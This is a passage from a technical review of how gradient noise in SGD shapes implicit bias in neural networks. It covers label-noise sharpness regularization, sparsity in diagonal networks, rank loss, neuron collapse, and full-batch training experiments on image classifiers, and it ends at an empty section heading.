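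In the four-input network, the sharpness on the zero-loss set is the sum of all the squared weights. For given coefficients, this sum is smallest when the two weights in each pair have equal size, and it then equals twice the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. This minimum is 3 at s = 1/4 and 2 at s = 0. Label noise balances the weights in each pair, which does not change the function. It also lowers s, which moves the prediction on the new input from 0 toward 1.

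s changes slowly. With a learning rate η of 0.01, noise of variance 1, one example per batch and balanced weights, a small s takes about 10,000 steps to halve. The first proof, by Blanc and colleagues, covered only about η^(−1.6) steps, during which the weights move a distance proportional to η^0.4. Damian and colleagues consider that distance too small to affect a model's predictions. *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) extended the analysis to a number of steps proportional to η⁻², enough for the weights to move a distance that does not shrink with the learning rate.

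At large learning rates, the regularizer of Damian and colleagues grows faster than sharpness as the largest second derivative approaches the stability threshold of 2/η. For a direction whose second derivative is 90% of the threshold, the penalty is about 2.6 times what the small-learning-rate formula gives. Momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous step to each new one, also strengthens the regularizer, by about tenfold at the common setting of 0.9.

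The drift toward low sharpness requires the noise in each direction to be proportional to the curvature, as it is when every target receives independent noise of the same strength. Uneven label noise breaks this relation, so SGD can select sharp solutions, as Xu and colleagues found. Li and colleagues derive an equation for general noise, in which noise across the zero-loss set causes a systematic drift and noise along it causes a random walk. The drift need not lower any fixed quantity. Damian and colleagues construct an example in which SGD with ordinary batch noise cycles forever instead of settling on a preferred solution.

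Damian and colleagues also tested label noise on ResNet18, an image classifier, using the CIFAR10 images. They started from two networks that already classified every training image correctly. One came from full-batch gradient descent and had a test accuracy of 76%. The other had first memorized random labels and had a test accuracy of only 48%. They then continued training while flipping labels with a probability of 0.2. Test accuracy rose as sharpness fell, and the first network reached the accuracy of ordinary SGD from a random start, while the second came within 1% of it.

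Both starting networks already classified the training images perfectly, so the gain in test accuracy required a change in the function they computed. But the noise came from deliberately flipped labels, and according to the theory, ordinary batch noise would have left both networks unchanged. The correlation with sharpness also does not show that lower sharpness caused the better accuracy.

### Sparser solutions in diagonal networks

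Batch noise disappears once the network fits the data perfectly, but before then it can affect which function the network learns. The four-input network, like the earlier two-input model, is a diagonal linear network. As in the two-weight model, each SGD step multiplies the imbalance u² − w² of a pair of weights by 1 − η²g², where g is the slope of the batch loss with respect to the product uw. Gradient flow keeps the imbalance constant, and its size influences which function gradient flow learns.

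A coefficient changes at a rate of −(u² + w²)g. If the imbalance is large, u² + w² stays almost constant while the coefficients grow, so training behaves like ordinary linear regression and ends at the solution with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. If the imbalance is small, u² + w² is roughly twice the size of the coefficient, so large coefficients grow faster than small ones and training ends near a sparse solution.

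Suppose every pair in the four-input network starts at u = 0.6 and w = 0, an imbalance of 0.36. Under gradient flow, s ends at 0.15 and the network returns 0.41 on the new input. If noise halves the imbalance during training, s ends at about 0.11 and the network returns 0.58. Noise that only rebalances equivalent weights therefore changes the function learned, because it changes how the rest of training proceeds.

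Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion, in *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, prove this for a continuous-time model of SGD without label noise. With high probability, the process ends at the solution that gradient flow would select from a smaller starting scale. For inputs of average squared size 1, the effective scale is

starting scale × exp(−2η × total training loss over time)

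where the total is the area under the loss curve. The slower the loss falls, the more the scale shrinks and the sparser the result. The proof requires the gradient noise to be a combination of the training inputs, as it is in SGD. Isotropic noise, which has the same strength in every direction, would not satisfy this condition.

The researchers checked the formula on a problem with 40 training examples and 100 inputs, of which only five mattered. They computed the effective scale from an SGD run, then started full-batch gradient descent at that scale, and it converged to about the same solution as SGD. This is good evidence about the mechanism because the full-batch run had no noise and differed from an ordinary one only in its starting weights.

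Pesme and colleagues say that the noisy solution always generalizes better, but this assumes the true rule is sparse. If the true coefficients in the four-input network were (3/4, 1/4, 1/4, −1/4), a smaller imbalance would increase the error on the new input.

The effect of noise also depends on the size of the starting weights. If they are very large, the network fits the data before its weights change much, so little noise accumulates. Pesme and colleagues observed that SGD and gradient flow then reach the same solution, although they did not prove it. Label noise removes this limit because it adds to the total in the exponent for as long as it continues.

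Li and colleagues prove that, from almost any starting weights, SGD with label noise can learn a true rule that uses κ of d inputs. It needs a number of examples proportional to κ ln d, a small enough learning rate and long enough training. Full-batch gradient descent from very large weights needs a number of examples proportional to d. With 100 examples and 10,000 inputs, its expected error is at least 99% of the error of predicting zero. However, full-batch gradient descent from small weights also finds sparse solutions, so label noise is only one way to reach them.

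### Loss of rank in linear networks

The factor 1 − η²g² also appears when two hidden neurons share an input and an output. If a₁ and a₂ are their incoming weights and b₁ and b₂ their outgoing weights, the network computes (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)x. Each SGD step multiplies a₁b₂ − a₂b₁ by exactly 1 − η²g². When this quantity is zero, the two neurons are scaled copies of each other.

Varre, Sagitova and Flammarion, in *SGD vs GD*, generalize this to linear networks with one hidden layer. They collect all the weights in a matrix Θ with one row for each hidden neuron and one column for each input and each output. Gradient flow keeps the determinant of ΘᵀΘ constant, so if the columns of Θ start linearly independent, they stay independent and its rank does not fall. With label noise, the determinant decays exponentially toward zero from any start, reaching it only in the limit. The decay rate is proportional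 to the learning rate and the strength of the noise.

A determinant near zero means that at least one singular value of Θ, the strength of one of its independent directions, is near zero, but the theorem does not guarantee that more than one vanishes. The theorem is also uninformative if the hidden layer has fewer neurons than there are inputs and outputs combined, because the determinant is then zero from the start. To explain why several singular values fall in practice, Varre and colleagues derive equations for how they change during training in a network with one output. Noise pushes the singular values apart and pulls the smallest toward zero, but the researchers have not fully solved these equations.

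In the main simulation, a network with ten hidden neurons learned a linear function from five inputs to two outputs. The three smallest singular values of the first layer fell toward zero with label noise but stayed at their original scale without it. The 1,000 training examples were more than enough to determine the function, so the lost directions contributed nothing to the final outputs. In this case, noise simplified the weights without changing the function learned.

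Rank can affect the function learned when the data are incomplete. Suppose a network has to fill in a 2×2 table in which three entries are known to be 1. If the table has rank one, its rows are multiples of each other, so the missing entry must also be 1. A matrix Θ with four independent columns would force this result only if three of its four singular values vanished, and the theorem guarantees this for only one.

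As in diagonal networks, batch noise without label noise also reduces the determinant, but only by an amount that depends on the total loss during training. Varre and colleagues show that full-batch gradient descent with finite steps has a similar, limited effect. The sharp contrast is therefore between gradient flow, which keeps the determinant constant, and persistent noise, which drives it to zero.

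### Neurons that vanish or merge

Noise can also remove neurons that would have lowered the training loss. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) studies invariant sets, regions of weight space that SGD never leaves once it enters them. If all the incoming and outgoing weights of a neuron are zero, and its activation function returns zero at zero, every batch gives these weights a zero gradient, so the neuron stays off. Two neurons with identical weights receive identical gradients from every batch, so they remain identical. A hidden layer of 100 neurons has 100 invariant sets of the first kind, one per neuron, and 4,950 of the second, one per pair.

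These sets come from symmetries. Flipping the signs of all of a neuron's weights leaves the function unchanged for an odd activation function such as tanh, and approximately unchanged near zero for many others. The flip leaves the weights themselves unchanged only when they are all zero. Similarly, swapping two neurons leaves the weights unchanged only when the neurons are identical. Gradient noise does not favor either ordering of a pair of neurons, but it can draw the weights to the boundary where the two orderings coincide.

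The attraction arises because the noise shrinks near the set. If a single weight θ is near zero and each example's loss has slope hθ, where h varies between examples, then one SGD step on a single example multiplies θ by 1 − ηh, where η is the learning rate. If η is 0.1 and h is −5 for half of the examples and 4 for the others, the average of h is −0.5. Zero is then a local maximum of the training loss, and full-batch gradient descent moves θ away from it, multiplying θ by 1.05 per step. SGD multiplies θ by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. One step of each kind gives a factor of 0.9, so after 100 steps θ has typically shrunk to about 0.5% of its starting value. The average over many runs still grows, but only because a few runs have unusually many growth steps.

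For a continuous-time model of SGD with one weight, Chen and colleagues prove that zero attracts the weight if

L″(0) + ½D″(0) > 0

and does not attract it if the sum is negative. Here L″ is the second derivative of the training loss, and D is η/2B times the variance of the gradient across examples. In the example, L″(0) is −0.5 and ½D″(0) is 0.1 × 20.25/2, or about 1.01, so the sum is positive. With a batch size of 10 the second term falls to about 0.10, and the weight moves away from zero.

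Attraction here is local. A weight that starts close enough to zero stays close with high probability, but the condition does not guarantee that training will bring other weights that close.

This route changes the function directly, because the network loses a feature that full-batch training would have used. The network is most likely to lose features whose benefit is small on average but varies greatly between examples. Chen and colleagues find that removing such features improves generalization in a simple linear model. They use this to explain why a long early phase with a large learning rate helps, although the same attraction can raise the training loss. Unlike survival of the flattest, this collapse does not require a competitor.

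### Orbit volume

A different argument starts from the number of weight settings that compute each function. Weight settings connected by a symmetry form an orbit. For a coefficient θ = uv with both weights positive, each orbit is a hyperbola. *Understanding and inverse design of implicit bias in stochastic learning* models SGD as gradient flow with isotropic noise of strength σ²/β. If this process has a long-run distribution, the probability of a weight setting is proportional to exp(−βL/σ²), where L is the loss. All settings on one hyperbola have the same loss, so they are equally likely, and how strongly SGD prefers a function depends on how much room its hyperbola takes up in weight space.

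Each hyperbola is infinitely long, so adding up its settings gives an infinite total. The paper instead counts only settings near the line u = v, in a band where ½(u² − v²) is almost zero. The width of this band is proportional to 1/√(u² + v²), so it narrows with distance from the origin. Along the line, the probability gains a factor proportional to 1/√θ. The same factor would result from adding a term to the loss:

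effective loss = L(θ) + (σ²/2β) log θ

The extra term favours small coefficients, and the paper bases its explanation of sparsity on this. If L is ½(θ − 1)² and σ²/2β is 0.01, the local minimum moves from θ = 1 to about 0.99.

However, the correction depends on the unit of measurement and the choice of band. The formula gives probability per unit of distance along the line. Per unit of θ, the extra term is twice as large. If the band has a fixed width in log(u/v), each function gets an equal share of weight space and the term disappears. The paper argues that its band is the natural choice, but isotropic noise, unlike SGD noise, does not keep the weights near balance and so does not keep them inside the band.

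Isotropic noise is also a poor model of SGD, because batch gradients have no component along the hyperbola and vanish at a perfect fit. SGD's noise therefore generally does not produce the long-run distribution that the formula starts from.

Menon, Stromme and Vacher (2026), in *On the implicit regularization of Langevin dynamics with projected noise*, study Langevin dynamics with the noise along the orbits removed. They prove that this process has the same distribution at every time as one with isotropic noise and an additional drift toward orbits of smaller volume. The proof requires that the symmetry preserve all distances, as a rotation does, and leave the starting distribution unchanged. It therefore does not cover the rescaling u → cu, v → v/c, which changes distances.

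For example, under rotations in three dimensions, the orbits are spheres with area proportional to the square of the radius. Isotropic noise tends to increase the radius because larger spheres have more area. Noise that acts only along the radius has no such tendency, so the extra drift in the equivalent process exactly cancels the outward push. The bias toward small orbits is therefore relative to isotropic noise. Compared with noise-free training, the projected noise in this example does not systematically increase or decrease the radius.

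Orbit volume can matter for rotations as well, because the area of a sphere changes with its radius and points at different radii can represent different functions. This contradicts the earlier paper, which leaves out symmetry groups such as rotations on the grounds that their orbits have constant volume.

### Solvable cases in which noise selects little

In some networks that researchers can analyse almost completely, the starting weights or the data determine the result and noise has little influence. *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* (Bocchi, Regimbeau and colleagues, 2026) studies networks whose hidden neurons square their summed input. A "student" network learns to imitate a fixed "teacher" network, training on each example only once. When the networks have very many inputs, ordinary differential equations describe the overlaps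 between their weights. For a student with six neurons, a teacher with three and a learning rate of 0.01, these equations closely matched the average of ten simulations with 10,000 inputs.

Rotating the student's hidden neurons into one another does not change its output, so the perfect solutions form a continuous set. With six student neurons and three teacher neurons, this set has 12 dimensions. At a small learning rate, the equations conserve a matrix that describes how the student's neurons are oriented relative to the teacher's. As a result, training ends at the perfect solution closest to the starting weights, regardless of the noise.

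This result is weaker evidence against noise as a source of implicit bias than it may seem. All the perfect solutions compute the teacher's function, so they all generalize equally well. They also differ only by rotations, and the entropic loss does not break rotational symmetry. Finally, Bocchi and colleagues obtain the conserved matrix in the limit of a small learning rate, which removes the effect of noise by turning one-pass SGD into gradient flow on the loss over all possible data.

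*Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* keeps the noise in its equations. It splits the target function into modes, independent patterns that each link one combination of inputs to one combination of outputs. From small starting weights, gradient flow learns the modes in order of strength, strongest first, with a plateau in the loss before each. SGD keeps this order in the experiments but usually takes longer to learn each mode.

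The noise in a mode rises and then falls as the network learns that mode. Without label noise, it peaks when the mode reaches half its final strength in a two-layer network, and 60% in a four-layer network. The noise then falls to zero, and each mode settles at exactly the value that gradient flow would reach. With label noise, the mode keeps fluctuating around approximately that value. For a mode of strength 1 in a two-layer network, with label noise of variance 0.1 and a ratio of learning rate to batch size of 0.01, these fluctuations have a standard deviation of about 0.03.

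The equations for separate modes assume that neighbouring layers stay balanced throughout training, so they exclude the effect found in diagonal networks, where noise changes the function by reducing an initial imbalance. The researchers report that their main predictions hold qualitatively in simulations without exact balance. But those simulations also start from small weights, for which gradient flow already favours simple solutions, so noise can change less.

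### Assumptions behind the different results

The amount of data explains much of the disagreement. In the work by Bocchi and colleagues and in the study of deep linear networks, every training step uses new examples from a distribution that determines the function completely. The diagonal networks are instead trained repeatedly on the same set, which has fewer examples than the network has inputs. In the four-input network, adding the training example (1, −1, −1, 1) with target 1 would force s to be zero. Noise could then still rebalance the weights, but it could not affect the final function.

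When fresh noise is added to the labels at every step, the weights keep drifting along the zero-loss set after the network has fitted the data. In the sparse problem of Li and colleagues, the network eventually learns the same function from almost any starting weights. Without label noise, the drift stops once the network fits the data, so its effect depends on how much error the network makes before then, and therefore on the starting weights and the speed of training. Fixed errors in the targets don't sustain the drift if the network can memorize them, because every batch gradient still falls to zero.

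At learning rate η, fitting the data takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η, whereas the drift under label noise takes a number proportional to 1/η². As with the noise equilibria, the conclusion therefore depends on whether an analysis covers the longer period. In the four-input network, reducing the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 makes a small s take longer to halve, about a million steps. The theorems for small learning rates also cover only movement within one connected valley, not jumps between valleys, which Li and colleagues expect to take exponentially long.

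Strong noise could also limit the finding that modes appear in order of strength, by preventing the network from learning the weakest modes while leaving the order of the stronger ones unchanged. Consider one linear neuron with an input of variance 1, a weak true coefficient m and label noise of variance σ². Applying the reasoning behind the collapse condition to its two weights shows that both shrink toward zero if m is below about ησ²/2B. With a batch size of 1, this threshold is 0.0005 for a learning rate of 0.01 and noise of variance 0.1, and 0.05 for a learning rate of 0.1 and noise of variance 1.

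## Experiments that track which weights gradient noise selects

In the two-weight model, SGD with label noise should shrink the imbalance u² − w² to zero, while full-batch gradient descent should hardly change it. Ziyin and colleagues tested this by training the model in three ways on the loss (uwx − y)². They drew x from a normal distribution and set y to x plus random noise, so the loss was lowest at uw = 1.

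Full-batch gradient descent kept the imbalance at its starting value, and SGD brought it to zero. The third kind of run used full-batch gradients with independent Gaussian noise of equal strength added to both weights, and the imbalance drifted without limit. After 500 steps, the SGD runs had settled at u² = w², with small fluctuations mostly across the curve uw = 1, while the runs with Gaussian noise were still spreading out along the curve.

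Randomness alone doesn't balance the weights. Finite steps alone don't either, since full-batch gradient descent also takes finite steps but doesn't balance them. SGD's preference for balanced weights affected only how the weights represented the function, not which function the network computed.

Stronger noise also affects the function the network learns. Ziyin and colleagues compared the two-weight model with ordinary regression, which has a single weight v in place of the product uw. They used ratios of learning rate to batch size of 0.05 and 0.5. In the regression, the distribution of v stayed centred on the best value, and the higher ratio only made outliers more common. In the two-weight model, the ratio strongly affected which values of uw were common. According to their formula for the long-run distribution, both weights collapse to zero above a critical ratio, so the network learns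 nothing.

### Balanced noise in wider networks

Ziyin and colleagues also trained a ReLU network with about 8,000 weights (20 inputs, 200 hidden neurons and 20 outputs) to copy its input under label noise. The total squared weights of the two layers became approximately equal, and their gradient noise almost exactly equal. This fits the law of balance, but it is only weak evidence that training balances the noise rather than the weights, because the two conditions nearly coincide when a network has as many outputs as inputs and equal noise on every output. The experiment also had no full-batch run for comparison.

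In their work on noise equilibria, Ziyin and colleagues ran a sharper test on a two-layer linear network, varying how evenly the inputs were spread across directions. SGD gave the two layers equal norms only when the inputs varied equally in every direction. Otherwise the norms differed about as much as the theory predicted, and the gap between prediction and result shrank as the learning rate decreased. Full-batch gradient descent with weight decay always made the norms equal, so weight decay cannot explain the unequal norms under SGD.

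They then varied the label noise and started every run from the same weights. SGD's final weights again matched the prediction, while full-batch descent's were off by more than a factor of ten. Label noise that averages zero does not change which linear function fits best, so these runs test only how the weights represent that function.

The choice among equivalent weights can affect whether training works. When Ziyin and colleagues trained a small matrix-factorization model from a common initialization scheme, SGD diverged at a learning rate of 0.008. It remained stable at that rate if they first trained for 5,000 steps at 0.001. During those steps, SGD moved the weights to a flatter region, where larger steps are safe. Full-batch gradient descent changed the sharpness only slightly.

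Deeper linear networks also showed the predicted pattern. When they were trained without weight decay on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, their middle layers converged to the same norm, whether those layers started with equal or random norms. The first and last layers ended with different norms, as expected, because the inputs and the label noise also affect them.

The theory covers exact symmetries, but Ziyin and colleagues found similar behaviour in a two-layer tanh network, which has no rescaling symmetry. They trained the network to copy 40 inputs, with label noise of variance 5 on one output and 1 on the others. After 10,000 steps of SGD, the two layers had the matching structure that the linear theory predicts, but after full-batch descent they did not. The result was the same with ReLU and two other activation functions. In nonlinear networks, however, solutions with different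 weights may also compute different functions.

In *Neural Thermodynamics*, Ziyin and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network on MNIST images to imitate another ReLU network. They tracked how balanced each neuron was, meaning how close the gradients of its incoming and outgoing weights were to equal. Each neuron became more balanced as the average squared batch gradient fell. Balance had no such relation to the training loss, which suggests that the network was not becoming balanced simply because it fitted the data better.

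Another experiment tested whether separately trained networks learn the same representation. Two six-layer networks were trained on differently transformed MNIST images. After training, every hidden layer of one was aligned with every hidden layer of the other. The result held for both linear and tanh networks. With weight decay, the universal alignment disappeared, as the theory predicts.

The researchers also compared two much larger networks, vision transformers with 86 million and about 300 million weights, both already trained on the ImageNet image collection. The networks' layers were positively aligned too, but the researchers did not vary the noise in this comparison, so the alignment could have other causes, such as the shared training data.

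In another experiment, researchers trained ResNet18 on CIFAR10 and lowered the learning rate after 100 passes through the data. The batch gradients then grew, while a second reduction after 150 passes had little effect. The entropic loss explains the growth, because its penalty on large batch gradients is proportional to the learning rate. However, a lower learning rate weakens both the random fluctuations and the finite-step effects, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed.

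### Balance from small starting weights

*Understanding and inverse design of implicit bias in stochastic learning* reports three further tests of balance, none with a full-batch comparison. In the first, a ReLU network with three inputs, 16 hidden neurons, one output and 64 weights learned to imitate a fixed network of the same shape. The researchers tracked the ratio of each hidden neuron's outgoing weight to the length of its incoming weights. They rescaled the starting weights so that these ratios ranged from about 0 to 4. All the ratios came close to 1 after about 30,000 steps, and the loss reached 0.063 after 500,000 steps.

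The second test used an attention layer with 384 weights. Matching query and key columns started with very different lengths, but the ratios of their lengths approached 1 after about 35,000 steps. The loss reached 0.068 after 300,000 steps.

These results don't show an effect of noise, because the starting weights were so small that noise-free training would have given nearly the same ratios. Suppose a ReLU neuron starts with an outgoing weight of 0.16 and incoming weights of length 0.04, a ratio of 4. Gradient flow, which has no noise, keeps the difference between their squares at 0.024, so if training raises their product from 0.0064 to 1, the ratio falls to 1.012. The attention layer also started with much smaller weights than the layer it was trained to imitate.

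Label noise would select a different ratio from the final one in the ReLU test. With three independent inputs of equal variance, the noise balances when the incoming weights are √3 times as long as the outgoing weight, an outgoing-to-incoming ratio of about 0.58. At the learning rate of 0.00005, with batches of eight and label noise of variance 0.01, drifting to that ratio would take billions of steps. The paper's prediction of 1 comes from a theory with isotropic noise, which made the imbalance drift without limit in the two-weight model.

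In the third test, the model had to complete a 20 × 20 table of rank two from 80 of its 400 entries. The model was the product of two 20 × 20 matrices (800 weights), so it could represent a table of any rank. By 500,000 steps, only two singular values had grown, and they matched the true values of 15 and 5. The two matrices also became balanced. The outcome here affects which function the model learns, because many tables match the known entries but differ in the rest. But the entries of both matrices started at about 0.1, and gradient flow, which has no noise, also favours low rank when it starts from small weights. The known entries contained no noise, so the batch noise faded as the model fitted them.

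The same paper shows that the parametrization can strongly affect the function a model learns. The researchers sampled a signal containing only three of 64 possible frequencies at 32 points, with some measurement error. A model with one weight per frequency fitted the points but generalized poorly, while a model that used a product of two weights for each frequency found the right three. Both models were trained with SGD, so the comparison isolates the effect of the product, not of the noise. The weights in the product model started at about 0.0001, small enough that gradient flow would also favour sparse solutions.

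### Uneven label noise and sharp solutions

Xu and colleagues used sharpness to track which weights SGD selects. Many researchers expect SGD to find flat solutions, but others have observed sharpness rising during training. Xu and colleagues point out that such observations depend on the starting weights. If training always ends at the same sharpness, SGD will appear to favor sharp solutions when it starts from flatter weights and flat solutions when it starts from sharper ones. They therefore calculated the final sharpness in a model where all the best-fitting weights compute the same function.

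The model is a linear network with D layers, f(x) = W_D ⋯ W₁x, and the loss is half the squared error on targets Vx plus label noise. Multiplying one layer by an invertible matrix and the next by its inverse keeps the function the same but can make the sharpness arbitrarily high. Xu and colleagues assume that SGD minimizes the entropic loss at a very small learning rate, so that among the weights that fit best, it selects those with the smallest average squared batch gradient.

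Sharpness is the sum of the outputs' sensitivities to small changes in the weights, where each sensitivity is the squared length of that output's gradient. When only label noise remains, the average squared gradient for single examples is also a sum of these sensitivities, but each is multiplied by its output's noise variance. If one output is much noisier than another, SGD can therefore reduce the average squared gradient by making the noisy output less sensitive, even if the quiet one becomes so much more sensitive that the sharpness rises.

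For a three-layer network that copies two independent inputs of variance 1, with label noise of standard deviation 1 on one output and σ on the other, the predicted sharpness is

2(1 + 1/σ) × [2(1 + σ)(1 + σ²)]^(1/3) + [4(1 + σ)²/(1 + σ²)]^(2/3)

This equals 12, the lowest possible value for this function, when σ = 1, and about 258 when σ = 0.01. More generally, with other properties of the data fixed, sharpness grows at least as fast as the square root of the ratio of the largest to the smallest noise variance, and at most in proportion to that ratio. Adding layers mainly multiplies the result.

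Xu and colleagues tested this three-layer network with noise of standard deviation 10 on one output and either 10 or 0.1 on the other. They trained it for 100,000 steps on fresh data, with a learning rate of 0.01 and a batch size of 10. The network reached the minimum sharpness when the noise was equal, but its sharpness rose during training when the noise was unequal. Runs that started from weights of different sizes ended at the same sharpness.

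To test whether this rise required randomness, Xu and colleagues switched from SGD to full-batch gradient descent on 1,000 examples partway through training, and the rise stopped. Full-batch descent still took finite steps, so step size alone did not cause the rise. Differences between starting points could not explain the result either, because the same network continued from the same weights. This is strong evidence that gradient noise moved the weights among equivalent settings, although the researchers made the switch only in a linear network.

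*Neural Thermodynamics* found the same dependence on label noise in experiments on two-layer linear networks. In one run with rising sharpness, the squared gradient fell at first, as expected, but later rose along with the sharpness. The entropic loss with only its first correction cannot explain this later rise, which Ziyin and colleagues attribute to higher-order effects of the learning rate that matter more as the loss gets sharper.

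Xu and colleagues then trained a nonlinear network with four hidden ReLU neurons to imitate one with 100. Both networks had two inputs and two outputs. Training led to a sharper solution when the label noise had a standard deviation of 3 on one output and 0.03 on the other than when it was 3 on both. They found the same effect in recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, and in a small transformer with two attention heads, which processed sequences of four vectors with eight numbers each. In both cases, a network with four hidden units learned to imitate one with 100.

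As the researchers made the noise more uneven, sharpness rose and then levelled off. Xu and colleagues attribute the plateau to training time, because networks approach the sharpest solutions very slowly when the noise is very uneven. The four-neuron networks were too small to copy their targets exactly, so different noise may have led them to different functions. These tests show that the association between uneven noise and sharpness extends beyond linear networks, but they don't show that SGD selected among weights that compute the same function.

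The largest network in these tests had about 100,000 weights and classified MNIST digits. The researchers added noise to the ten numbers that encode the correct class, with standard deviation 10 for five classes and either 1 or 10 for the other five. Uneven noise again gave a sharper solution. However, they converted the noisy numbers nonlinearly into probabilities before training, so changing the noise also changed the average targets and the function that fits them best. Even full-batch descent might therefore have ended at a different sharpness.

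Xu and colleagues suggest that uneven noise could also make language models sharper. A word such as "the" is often easy to predict, while nouns and verbs are harder, so the randomness of the targets differs greatly between words. Xu and colleagues did not test this on a language model, and they trained their small transformer on random numbers, not text.

### Vanishing and duplicated neurons

Gradient noise can also draw neurons toward zero or toward each other, which restricts the functions a network can compute. Chen and colleagues looked for this effect in two image classifiers with more than ten million weights each, VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. In both, they replaced ReLU with GELU, a smoother activation function, because ReLU's rescaling symmetry would have made collapsed neurons harder to identify.

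A neuron counted as vanished if its incoming and outgoing weights were below 10% of the largest in its layer. Two neurons counted as duplicates if their weights differed by less than 10% of their size. VGG-16 had large groups of near-duplicates in several layers after 100,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, and ResNet18 had them after a million steps at 0.02. Neurons with similar incoming weights also had similar outgoing weights, as the theory requires for a true merger.

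Larger learning rates generally left fewer independent neurons. In VGG-16, the share of independent neurons fell sharply where the layer width doubles from 256 to 512, which suggests that training was removing spare capacity. When Chen and colleagues varied the batch size at a fixed learning rate of 0.02, the number of independent neurons changed in a complex way, which they call surprising. If gradient noise were the main cause of the reduction, smaller batches should have had the same effect as larger learning rates.

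Weight decay is a possible alternative cause, because all these runs used a weight decay of 0.0005 and momentum of 0.9. With these settings, a weight that receives no other gradient shrinks over 100,000 steps by a factor of about 150 at a learning rate of 0.01 and by a factor of e⁵⁰ at 0.1. Weight decay can therefore remove unused neurons without noise, and does so faster at larger learning rates. It also reduces the difference between two neurons if nothing in the training data keeps them different.

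Chen and colleagues varied the noise by assigning wrong labels to a random share of each batch, while keeping the learning rate at 0.01 for VGG-16 and 0.02 for ResNet18. Over a million training steps, more label noise led to fewer independent neurons. This supports a role for randomness, but wrong labels also weaken the average signal from the data, which gives weight decay more influence. Training on the full dataset at each step, with each label replaced by its average under the noise, would distinguish the two explanations.

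A simulation with a linear network isolates the effect of the noise better. The network had 64 inputs and 64 outputs, and learned from 1,024 examples of a rank-eight function with errors in the targets. Chen and colleagues trained it for 50,000 steps at a high learning rate, then 10,000 steps at a tenth of that rate, changing only the strength of the gradient noise between runs. Across 256 repetitions, stronger noise gave a lower test error after the learning rate dropped. In the first phase, the noise had pushed weak patterns close to zero, and the network had too little time to learn them afterwards. Many of these patterns were due to errors in the targets. But the researchers had aligned the starting weights and the noise with the patterns in the data so that each pattern evolved separately, which ordinary training does not guarantee.

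They then looked for the same process in the image classifiers. At a learning rate of 0.1, training loss and test accuracy had levelled off by 10,000 steps. They lowered the rate to 0.01 after 10,000, 20,000 or 40,000 steps and averaged the results over eight runs. Networks whose rate was lowered later had fewer independent neurons at the time of the reduction and reached higher final test accuracy.

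The gain in accuracy means that the longer first phase changed the function, not just the representation. But the loss of neurons may not have caused the gain, since the researchers did not remove or restore neurons independently of training time. The longer phase also gave weight decay more time to act, and the researchers did not test in these runs whether full-batch descent would have benefited in the same way.

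## Experiments that remove or replace gradient noise

Other researchers have removed gradient noise from training, either by computing the gradient on all the training data at every step or by searching for weights without using gradients. If noise is the reason SGD finds functions that generalize, networks trained in these ways should do worse on new data than networks trained with SGD.

### Full-batch training of image classifiers

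In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) trained ResNet-18 on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. The network classified 95.70% of held-out images correctly when trained by SGD with batches of 128, but only 75.42% when trained by full-batch gradient descent with the same settings.

These runs differed in more than noise. In 300 passes through the data, SGD took 117,000 steps, while full-batch descent took 300. Full-batch training was also unstable, with sudden jumps in the loss. Geiping and colleagues therefore changed the full-batch procedure in stages.

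| Training procedure | Steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full-batch, same settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Full-batch, longer training, new learning-rate schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| Same, with a cap on the length of the gradient | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| Same, with a gradient penalty and twice the learning rate | 3,000 | 95.68% |

The cap, known as gradient clipping, prevents a steep loss from moving the weights very far in one step. Clipping and longer training brought the training loss close to that of SGD and closed about nine-tenths of the accuracy gap without any substitute for noise. The penalty, applied to the squared length of the gradient on each of many small, fixed blocks of training images, closed the rest. Doubling the learning rate helped only in combination with the penalty, and without it slightly lowered the accuracy, to 93.75%.

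The same recipe slightly outperformed SGD on ResNet-50, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121. On VGG-16, with a looser cap, it was about half a point worse.

These runs were still partly random, because the procedure randomly shifted and flipped the training images. To remove this randomness, the researchers made a fixed set of ten altered copies of each image before training. Full-batch training with clipping and the penalty then reached 95.11%, compared with 95.20% for SGD on the same copies. With no altered images, full-batch training reached 89.17%, while SGD reached 84.32% with its usual settings and 90.07% after retuning.

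### A penalty that imitates noise

Geiping and colleagues chose the penalty because it is the extra term in the entropic loss. They removed SGD's random fluctuations but added back the average push that, according to the theory, these fluctuations produce.

Their result is strong evidence against explanations that require randomness itself, such as chance escapes from sharp minima, at least for these image classifiers. It is compatible with the idea that noise acts by penalizing large batch gradients, so researchers cite the experiment on both sides. Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, in *Neural Redshift*, list it under the heading "It's not SGD", while *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* includes it in a review of work suggesting that noise matters.

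The penalty and the higher learning rate together reduced the error rate by about 30%, from 6.15% to 4.32%. Adding the penalty to SGD raised its accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. We would expect such a small gain if SGD already has an equivalent bias, but a network close to its best possible accuracy would also gain little from any penalty.

In SGD, the differences between batches matter more than their random order. When SGD used the same batches in the same order on every pass, its accuracy fell only from 95.70% to 95.25%. Geiping and colleagues attribute this small drop to batch normalization, because it nearly vanished with a type of normalization that does not depend on batches. Adding simple random noise to full-batch gradient descent did not raise its accuracy to SGD's level. One type of noise lowered the accuracy from 75% to 61%, and another raised it to 79%. Gaussian noise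 also did not reproduce SGD's balancing effect in the two-weight model.

Full-batch descent also affects training through its finite steps, which penalize large full-batch gradients. Learning rates reached 0.8 in these runs, and the jumps in the loss indicate that training was close to the edge of stability, where oscillations can change the balance of the weights. Clipping did not eliminate these jumps. The experiment therefore shows that training can succeed without gradient noise, but it does not rule out that finite-step effects are needed.

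### Guessing the weights

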